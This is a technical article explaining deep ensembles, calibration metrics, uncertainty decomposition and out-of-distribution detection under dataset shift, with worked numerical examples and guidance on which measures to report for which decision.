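# Calibration and out-of-distribution uncertainty of deep ensembles under dataset shift

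## What a deep ensemble reports and what dataset shift does to it

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that a developer trains separately on the same task and combines by averaging their predictions. The members usually share one architecture. Engineers have long combined models to make predictions more accurate. In the past decade, researchers have also used ensembles to judge how far to trust a prediction, especially when the data differ from the training data. For example, a network trained to grade eye scans from one clinic's camera may receive scans from another's. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for this purpose. They add that the advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks properly, and that an ensemble of five takes five times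 as much computation as a single network.

### Confidence and calibration

An image classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class on its list. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

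A confidence of 0.67 can be taken literally if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 67% of all the inputs where its confidence is about 0.67. It is overconfident if it gets fewer right and underconfident if it gets more right. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A better calibrated classifier can be less accurate. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time at a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 95% of the time at 0.99 is overconfident, though most users would still prefer the second.

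A softmax classifier must divide all its probability among the classes it was trained on, even when an input belongs to none of them. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from 2023, shows this with a classifier of handwritten digits that labels whatever the user draws as a digit and can label a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. Training puts few constraints on a network's output far from the training data, so two networks that agree on every digit may each be very confident about the shoe but pick different digits. Averaging their probabilities then gives a lower confidence than either network had alone.

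### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), at DeepMind, introduced deep ensembles in their current form in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each weight. Exact Bayesian computation is intractable for neural networks, and the approximations tend to be slow to train and hard to implement.

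Their recipe starts with the training loss, which should be a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best in expectation when the stated probabilities are the true ones. This asks for very little, since the standard cross-entropy loss already qualifies. The developer then trains $M$ networks, with $M = 5$ as the recommended default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the training data in a different random order. At prediction time the developer averages the members' probabilities with equal weight:

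$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M}$$

Every member of the ensemble trains on the whole dataset. Bagging, an older technique, makes the members differ by training each one on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, and that random initial weights and random ordering of the data gave enough variety.

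They also proposed adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs, chosen to raise the loss. It helped on some datasets, but its benefit on photographs of house numbers shrank as the ensemble grew, and they described it as not strictly necessary. The version without adversarial training is the one still used. For example, the benchmark in *probly* (2026) builds its ensemble from ten copies of a model that differ only in their starting weights and random batches.

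On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789. Five networks gave most of the improvement that ten did. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so these results don't show how ensembles perform under dataset shift.

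For regression, where the target is a number, each member outputs two values, a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one example is

$$\frac{\log \sigma_m^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}$$

A large predicted variance softens the penalty for a miss, and the logarithm charges for it. The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the $M$ Gaussians. For convenience Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

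$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\sigma_m^2(x) + \mu_m^2(x)\right) - \mu_*^2(x)$$

Suppose one member predicts 10 and another 14, each with variance 1. The combined mean is 12 and the combined variance is 5. One unit of that is the members' own average variance, and the other four come from the distance between their means. (The single Gaussian peaks at 12, a value neither member favoured, which is the price of the simplification.)

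The spread of predictions from ordinary networks trained on squared error, without a variance output, can understate uncertainty. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the spread of five such networks on a dataset of song release years, intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained 20%. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the same method gave a negative log-likelihood of 17.28, against 2.55 for one network that predicted its own variance and 2.41 for an ensemble of five networks that did so. Nearly all of that improvement came from learning the variance rather than from having several members. On some datasets, learning the variance made predictions slightly less accurate. For building energy use, typical errors were 2.09 with learned variance and 1.61 without.

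### Kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Its causes include sample bias, where the training set over-represents some cases, and non-stationarity, where the world changes after someone collects the data (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*). Researchers study shift with several kinds of test data, which call for different behaviour from the model.

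Corrupted inputs are test inputs that an experimenter has deliberately degraded, such as with blur or noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard example, ImageNet-C, which applies 75 algorithmic corruptions to ImageNet images, according to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ImageNet-C uses common kinds of damage rather than the worst-case perturbations an attacker would look for. Such data is convenient because the experimenter can raise the severity step by step and measure how accuracy and confidence change.

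Naturally collected test sets contain unedited data, such as new photographs of the same classes taken some years later or measurements made in different conditions. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) tested measures of regression uncertainty on data of this kind, the weather data from the Shifts collection. Several things usually change at once in such data and nobody controls how much, so a drop in accuracy is harder to explain. However, such data are closer to what a deployed system will face.

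Whether the inputs are corrupted or come from a new collection, the correct answer is still one of the classifier's classes, as when a photo of a dog is blurred. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, but confidence should fall with it. If blur cuts accuracy from 95% to 70%, average confidence should also drop to about 70%. Calibration means the same thing here as on familiar data, and an experimenter who has the labels can measure it the same way.

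Inputs of an unknown class are different because every prediction is an error, yet confidence can't fall to zero to match. With ten classes, the largest probability is never below 0.1. The model's outputs should instead let a user separate these inputs from familiar ones, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. This is harder when the inputs resemble the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, images of house numbers are far from the training data, while CIFAR-100's photographs of other kinds of animals and objects are near it. Gillis and Trappenberg list both pairings among the common tests.

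Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested their ensembles on unknown classes by training networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then feeding them NotMNIST, images of letters in the same size. They wanted the predicted probabilities to concentrate on one class for digits and spread out for letters. They measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. Entropy stayed low on digits but rose on letters as they added members. It rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less training because it uses one network, run many times with random units switched off. Dropout left a cluster of letters with entropy near zero, meaning that it confidently classified them as digits. The pattern repeated when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. An ImageNet ensemble trained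 only on dogs also became less certain about pictures of other things as they added members.

This was good evidence that averaging helps on unfamiliar classes, but it consisted mostly of histograms, with no number for how many unfamiliar inputs a user would catch at a given false alarm rate. Letters and digits are also fairly easy to tell apart.

### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The entropy in those histograms is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it serves as the ensemble's total uncertainty:

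$$H[\bar{p}] = -\sum_{k} \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An ensemble also provides something a single network can't, the separate predictions of its members. Disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average of the members' entropies:

$$\text{disagreement} = H[\bar{p}] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The disagreement among an ensemble's members equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from each member's prediction to the ensemble's. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the sum of these divergences instead of the average, so their figure is $M$ times as large, where $M$ is the number of members.

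An ensemble with two members and two classes, A and B, is enough to show how the quantities behave. The values below are in nats, each rounded separately.

| Members' probabilities for A / B | Average | Total uncertainty | Members' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| One 0.95 / 0.05, the other 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
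| Both 0.99 / 0.01, and the true class is B | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The pair at 0.60 and the opposed pair have almost the same total uncertainty, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. The disagreement column distinguishes them. When both members output 0.60, each is unsure and their predictions agree. In the opposed pair, each member is nearly certain, and total uncertainty is high only because their predictions conflict.

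Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. They interpret disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could remove. On this interpretation, collecting more examples like the one that both members scored at 0.60 would help little, but labelling the input that the opposed pair disagreed on would be useful. In regression, the variance similarly divides into the average of the members' variances and the variance of their means. The entropy and variance decompositions match only loosely, and *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) attributes the match to cases where each member's distribution is close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance.

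Treating the networks' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty is an interpretation of the arithmetic. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this quantity only makes sense if the parameters are random, and five networks trained from different random starts at best roughly approximate draws from a Bayesian distribution. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the model class and input features.

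Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) took the objection further in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A very large ensemble whose members' probabilities for class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1 is about as close to total ignorance as two classes permit. Yet its disagreement is only 0.28 bits out of a maximum of 1, and the formula attributes the remaining 0.72 to noise in the data. An ensemble with half its members at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1 scores the full 1 bit, although it has ruled out every probability in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that disagreement measures conflict more than ignorance.

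Their experiments with ensembles of ten networks support the same conclusion. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. This unknown class should raise the epistemic part of the ensemble's uncertainty, but the aleatoric part rose too. When they shrank images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply while disagreement between the networks stayed low and nearly flat. On CIFAR-10, the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part fell as they added training data.

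Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) give a reason for such results in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. With finite data, both terms are only estimates of what infinite data would reveal, and the estimates can be far off. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of the epistemic part fall to near-random performance when the data are ambiguous. Disagreement can still be a useful signal, but these findings mean that low disagreement is weak evidence that a model has seen enough data.

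The bottom row of the table shows a worse problem, which reinterpreting the figures can't fix. Both members put 0.99 on the wrong class. Total uncertainty is 0.056, disagreement is zero, and every figure in the row would be the same if A were the right answer. The formulas use only the members' probabilities, and no calculation on those probabilities alone can reveal an error that all members share because they learned the same misleading cue from the same data.

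In a mild instance from the original experiments, ensemble members trained on MNIST digits agreed most about the letter "I" and some forms of "J" among the NotMNIST letters. An "I" can be the same vertical stroke as a handwritten 1, so networks that classify the stroke correctly on MNIST will all classify it as a 1 on NotMNIST.

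## Choosing how to score uncertainty under shift

The networks that all read the letter "I" as a 1 gave no sign of the error, so only someone with the labels could find it. Scoring uncertainty under shift therefore requires labeled test data, or at least inputs known to belong to none of the training classes. The choice of measure also matters, because the common measures detect different failures, and some change under shift even when the probabilities are as well calibrated as before.

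### Scores for the whole prediction

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability the model gave to the true class $y_i$ of each of $n$ inputs:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \bar{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Lower negative log-likelihood is better. A prediction scores 0.11 if it gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 6.91 if it is 0.001. The score has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. If a model gives the true class a probability of one in a million on 1% of the inputs, those inputs alone add 0.14 to the average.

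NLL is a proper scoring rule, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha et al., 2020) reports a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy among image classifiers. Under shift, accuracy usually falls, and NLL gets worse even if the model's confidence falls to match. A two-class model that is right 95% of the time at a confidence of 0.95 has an NLL of 0.20. If blur lowers both accuracy and confidence to 70%, the model is still perfectly calibrated, but its NLL is 0.61.

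The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar{p}(k \mid x_i) - \mathbb{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. No prediction can add more than 2 to the sum, so the Brier score is less sensitive than NLL to a few confident errors. Ashukha and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which makes their CIFAR-10 scores a tenth of what the formula above gives. Brier scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they are normalized the same way.

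The Brier score has the advantage that it splits into parts. Take a yes/no outcome and group the $N$ predictions by the stated probability of "yes". Group $b$ holds $n_b$ predictions that all state $c_b$, and the outcome was "yes" in a share $a_b$ of them. With $\bar{a}$ as the overall share of "yes",

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{label uncertainty}}$$

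Reliability is the squared calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution measures how well the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones, and larger is better. Label uncertainty depends only on how common "yes" labels are in the test data.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half, and "yes" is correct in 80% and 20% of them, respectively. Reliability is 0.01, resolution is 0.09 and label uncertainty is 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.17. After a shift, the model gives the same probabilities, but "yes" is correct in 60% and 40% of cases. Reliability is now 0.09 and resolution 0.01, so the score rises to 0.33. Half of the increase comes from miscalibration, which a developer could correct by moving the probabilities closer to 0.5. The other half comes from the model's reduced ability to tell the cases apart, which no adjustment of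 the probabilities can restore.

The Brier score can also improve under shift simply because label uncertainty falls. If "yes" falls from 50% of cases to 10%, label uncertainty drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The score of a forecaster who always states the current base rate then improves by almost two thirds, although the forecaster still can't distinguish one case from another.

### Calibration error and how to game it

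The expected calibration error (ECE) isolates the part of the problem that the Brier score calls reliability. For $B$ bins, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, write it in terms of each bin's accuracy, $\text{acc}(b)$, and average confidence, $\text{conf}(b)$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

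A useless model can score perfectly on this. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every input is right 10% of the time at a confidence of 0.1, so its ECE is zero. It stays zero under any amount of blur or noise, as long as the classes stay balanced. Compare a classifier that is right on 70% of blurred images while stating a confidence of 0.80, with the rest of its probability spread evenly over the other nine classes:

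| Model on blurred images | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 for each class | 10% | 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Working classifier, overconfident | 70% | 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.51 |

The proper scoring rules put the two models in the right order and ECE reverses it. Always predicting the share of each class is one of two extreme cases that guarantee perfect calibration, as Wu and Gales observe in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021), the other being a model that has the true probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues add that a developer can't safely optimise ECE directly, because the constant prediction minimises it, and they describe that prediction as the result of an infinite temperature. (At a high but finite temperature an accurate classifier keeps its ranking of the classes. Its confidence sinks towards 0.1 while its accuracy stays where it was, so its ECE grows.)

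ECE also misses two kinds of error. First, errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. With the usual fifteen bins of equal width, the top bin runs from about 0.93 to 1. If half the predictions in it have confidence 0.94 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 1.00 and are right 94% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.97 and the bin contributes nothing to ECE. Second, the formula uses only the probability of the predicted class. In an example from *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), a diagnostic system gives a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of one of many other conditions, and a doctor needs the 10% to be accurate as well as the 50%.

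Nixon and colleagues' static calibration error extends the sum to all $K$ classes. It bins the probabilities for each class separately and averages the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k}\sum_{b} n_{bk}\,\left|\text{acc}_k(b) - \text{conf}_k(b)\right|$$

In this formula $n_{bk}$ is the number of inputs whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, $\text{conf}_k(b)$ is the average of those probabilities, and $\text{acc}_k(b)$ is the share of those inputs that belong to class $k$. Scoring per class can change how much a method appears to improve calibration. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. This reduced ECE by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but reduced a version of ECE computed class by class by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. When they ranked models by many variants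 of calibration error, the rankings agreed only moderately on CIFAR-10 and weakly on MNIST. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used implementation of "static calibration error" computes a different quantity from the one Nixon and colleagues defined. Evaluators should therefore name the code as well as the measure.

When there are many classes, most of the probabilities are tiny and can dominate a per-class average. Nixon and colleagues suggest ignoring probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. When Ashukha and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, the ranking of ensembling methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins.

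The root of the expected squared calibration error (rESCE) uses the same bins as ECE but squares the gaps:

$$\text{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right)^2}$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. A model that is off by 0.05 everywhere has an ECE and an rESCE of 0.05. A model that is off by 0.5 on a tenth of its predictions and exact on the rest also has an ECE of 0.05, but its rESCE is 0.16. The constant predictor still has an rESCE of zero.

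Squaring may also make the score on familiar data more informative about shifted data. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measured many networks on familiar and shifted test sets. Single networks' ECE on familiar data had little correlation with their ECE on shifted data. They report a strong correlation for rESCE, but its strength depends on the data. For CIFAR-10 against CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes pictures from ImageNet, familiar rESCE accounted for 63% of the variation in shifted rESCE among single models. For ImageNet against ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way, the figure was 9%, because the networks split into two groups by architecture. For the Brier score, the figures were 89% and 98%. Calibration therefore still has to be measured on the shifted data, even when rESCE on familiar data is known.

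### Estimating calibration error from a finite test set

The binned figure differs from the true calibration error for two reasons, which push in opposite directions. With unlimited data, binning can only understate the error, because errors of opposite sign cancel within bins. Kumar and colleagues prove this and, for any set of bins, construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also found that, for a recalibrated ImageNet network, 15 bins gave a calibration error (with squared gaps) of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

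With limited data, sampling noise inflates ECE. Twenty predictions at a confidence of 0.9 will rarely include exactly 18 correct ones, and even for a perfectly calibrated model the gap between accuracy and confidence will average about 0.05. ECE takes absolute values, so these gaps add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real CIFAR-10 network. On samples of 200 predictions, ECE with 15 equal-width bins was systematically large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which shrinks the measured difference between good and mediocre models.

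Two adjustments to the bins and one to the formula reduce the problem:

- **Equal-count bins.** Networks state high confidence for most familiar inputs, so one or two equal-width bins hold nearly everything and the rest are almost empty. Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error moves the edges so that each of $R$ bins holds the same number of predictions, and it averages over bins and classes: $\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k}\sum_{r}|\text{acc}_k(r)-\text{conf}_k(r)|$. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave lower bias for all the binned estimators they tested.
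- **Choosing the number of bins from the data.** Roelofs and colleagues' sweep estimator keeps adding equal-count bins until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. For ten networks, they checked whether each measure picked the same recalibration method as a careful estimate of the true error. Standard ECE did so for three and the sweep estimator for seven.
- **Subtracting the noise.** The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, removes from each squared gap the amount that chance alone would be expected to produce:

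$$\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left[\left(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\right)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(b)\left(1-\text{acc}(b)\right)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

Kumar and colleagues prove that the sample size the debiased estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the uncorrected estimate needs one that grows with the number of bins. Their result covers models that output a fixed set of values. For an ordinary network, whose confidence varies continuously, the correction removes the noise but can't recover errors that cancel inside a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found the debiased estimator better for well calibrated models and the sweep better for poorly calibrated ones. The sweep assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which they justify for test data from the training distribution, so the assumption needs checking before the sweep is used on shifted data.

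Shift complicates all these estimates because calibration error depends on both how accurate the model is at each confidence level and how often it assigns that level. Suppose a model is 60% accurate at confidence 0.6 but only 80% accurate at 0.9. If it assigns 0.9 to a tenth of familiar inputs and 0.6 to the rest, its ECE is 0.01. If it assigns 0.9 to half of the shifted inputs and 0.6 to the rest, its ECE is 0.05, even though its accuracy at each level is unchanged. Plotting accuracy against confidence for each dataset (a reliability diagram) shows which of the two has changed.

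Work from 2025 and 2026 studies this case as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input doesn't. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that such a shift leaves the accuracy at each confidence level unchanged if and only if the average true probability among inputs given that confidence stays the same. In their example, the inputs move from around −0.5 to around 0.5, while the model's confidence and the true probabilities are both symmetric about zero. The model is equally miscalibrated before and after the shift, with predictions at 0.75 confidence coming true half the time. An evaluator who has labels only for the unshifted data can weight them by how much more common each kind of input is in the shifted data, but Dong and colleagues warn that the result becomes unstable when those ratios are large.

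*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) proposes CKCE, an estimator that uses kernels (measures of similarity between points) and depends less on how often the model outputs each confidence. The paper simulated covariate shift by moving the centre of the inputs from −1 to 1 while keeping the labelling rule fixed. The estimate, computed from 1,000 inputs at each position, correctly stayed constant apart from sampling scatter. The simulation had one input variable and two classes, so it is only modest evidence about photographs.

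### Comparing methods after temperature scaling

NLL also depends on the overall sharpness of a model's probabilities, which is an accident of training. Temperature scaling removes this effect by dividing all the logits by one number $T$, which the developer chooses to minimise NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing methods by NLL without this step can give an arbitrary ranking.

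"Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning" recommends comparing methods by calibrated log-likelihood, the log-likelihood at the best temperature. Its clearest example is test-time augmentation, in which each member of an ensemble sees its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image. On ImageNet, this made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their raw negative log-likelihood. After a temperature was fitted to each ensemble, the augmented ones had the better log-likelihood. To compute the calibrated log-likelihood without a separate validation set, the paper splits the test set at random into two halves, fits the temperature on each half and scores the other, and averages over five such splits.

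On this basis they define the deep ensemble equivalent of a method. For a method $m$ that averages $k$ predictions, it is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does as well:

$$\text{DEE}_m(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \text{CLL}_{\text{DE}}(l) \ge \text{CLL}_m(k) \,\}$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, and linear interpolation gives the values between whole numbers of members. Measuring in ensemble members makes results comparable across datasets. Ashukha and colleagues found that popular methods that take less compute to train, such as Monte Carlo dropout, often have to average dozens of predictions to match an ensemble of only a few separately trained networks. Snapshot ensembles, which save copies of one network at several points in a long training run, came closest to separately trained ensembles on CIFAR. In one setting about 70 snapshots matched 100 separate networks, which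 Ashukha and colleagues took as a hint that the separate networks needed longer training.

Calibrated log-likelihood has drawbacks too. Its correlation with accuracy is even higher, above 0.95, so it adds little to an accuracy ranking. It also hides the miscalibration that users will face if nobody recalibrates the system. Ashukha and colleagues tested only on in-distribution data, and under shift a developer can't find the best temperature without new labels. An evaluator should therefore compute NLL on the shifted data twice, once with the temperature fitted on in-distribution data and once with a temperature fitted on half of the shifted labels and scored on the other half. The first result is what a user would get. The difference between the two shows how much reusing the old temperature worsens NLL.

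### Scores for numerical predictions

In regression, the counterpart of calibration is interval coverage. If a model gives a 95% interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$ for each target, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\,l_i \le y_i \le u_i\,]$$

should be close to 0.95. Coverage shares ECE's weakness. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval 95% of the time and an empty one otherwise has perfect coverage, so coverage means little without the average width of the intervals. It can also average out a local failure. If 90% of the test data are familiar and covered 97% of the time, and the shifted 10% are covered only 77% of the time, overall coverage is exactly 95%.

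The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a proper scoring rule that takes in the whole predicted distribution. With $F$ as the predicted cumulative distribution,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is in the units of the target, and for a single-number prediction it equals the absolute error. It rewards distributions that are narrow and in the right place. For large misses, it grows in proportion to the distance, while Gaussian NLL grows with the square, so CRPS penalizes overconfidence less. Suppose the true value is 10 units from the predicted mean. A model with a standard deviation of 1 gets a CRPS of 9.4 and an NLL of 50, leaving out the constant, while a model with a standard deviation of 10 gets 6.0 and 2.8. Under shift, CRPS suits users for whom the harm from an error grows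 with its size, and NLL is the better fit when a confident miss would be a disaster.

An evaluator must also state whether the score uses the ensemble's mixture of Gaussians or the single Gaussian that replaces it. The two members from earlier predicted 10 and 14, each with variance 1. If the true value is 12, the NLL is 2.92 under the mixture and 1.72 under the single Gaussian (constants included). If the true value is 10, the NLL is lower under the mixture, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

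### Scores for flagging and declining

When the shifted inputs belong to no known class, the system needs a score, such as total uncertainty or disagreement, that ranks them above familiar inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so its values are easy to compare but also easy to over-interpret.

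FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. (Evaluators who count unfamiliar inputs as the positive class use the same name for the share of familiar inputs flagged when the system catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.) Even a good FPR95 can mean many false alarms. With 10,000 familiar inputs, 100 unfamiliar ones and an FPR95 of 20%, the system flags 500 familiar inputs and 80 unfamiliar ones, so only 14% of its alarms are right. If lighting or cameras have also changed, familiar classes will look less familiar, and the old threshold may reject far more than 5% of them.

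The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) reflects false alarms through precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar. Recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system flags. The area depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set. A random ranking scores about 0.01 when 1% of the inputs are unfamiliar and 0.5 when half are, so a score from an evenly mixed benchmark is a poor guide to performance on a stream in which unfamiliar inputs are rare.

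Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies its own mistakes on known classes. Ashukha and colleagues show that these scores aren't comparable across models, because each model makes different mistakes. Suppose models A and B rank 100 images in the same order of confidence. Both misclassify two images near the middle of the order, and A also misclassifies the eight least confident images, which B gets right. A has an AUROC of 0.90 because most of its mistakes are easy to spot. B has an AUROC of 0.46, although it is never less accurate than A, whatever share of the images a user wants answered. This problem doesn't arise when AUROC measures detection of unfamiliar classes, because every model has to separate the same two sets of inputs. It does arise with adversarial attacks, which usually produce different inputs for each model.

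For mistakes on known classes, a better comparison plots accuracy against the share of inputs the system answers when it declines its least confident predictions first. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted accuracy against a confidence threshold, but Ashukha and colleagues point out that changing the temperature changes how many inputs pass a given threshold. Fixing the share answered largely removes that effect. In the example, the curves for A and B are the same up to 92 images answered, and B's is higher beyond that.

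### What to report for which decision

| Decision | Measures | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Which method to deploy | NLL and Brier score, with the familiar-data temperature and with a refitted one | Familiar test set, and each kind and severity of shift separately |
| Whether users can read confidence as a frequency | Reliability diagram and debiased squared calibration error with equal-count bins, per class if lower-ranked classes matter; accuracy beside them | Labelled data as close as possible to actual use |
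| Which cases to pass to a person | Accuracy against share answered | Familiar and shifted inputs in the expected proportions |
| Whether to reject unknown classes | AUROC, FPR95, and precision at the expected share of unfamiliar inputs | Near and far unfamiliar sets, reported separately |
| Whether to rely on a numerical forecast | CRPS, coverage and interval width | Each region or period separately |

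The evaluator should fix temperatures and rejection thresholds on held-out in-distribution data before using the shifted data, and should score a single member and the constant predictor alongside the ensemble. The evaluator should also check the labels, especially where inputs are ambiguous. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, scored classifiers against the full distribution of human annotators' answers. Temperatures fitted to majority labels gave worse Brier scores than temperatures fitted to the annotators' answers in all nine settings, by 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and by 0.045 to 0.134 for language tasks.

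Repeats have to cover randomness in both the test set and training. Resampling the test inputs with replacement, as Kumar and colleagues did 1,000 times to get 90% intervals, captures variation from the test set. When the test set contains several corrupted versions of each photograph, the evaluator should resample photographs and keep their versions together, since errors on those versions tend to occur together. Capturing variation from training requires retraining. Abe and colleagues trained five networks per architecture and formed five ensembles by leaving out one network at a time. This saves compute, but any two of those ensembles share three of their four members, so their spread understates how much a freshly trained ensemble would differ. Where compute allows, three to five ensembles that share no members give a more trustworthy range.

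## Averaging the members and recalibrating the result

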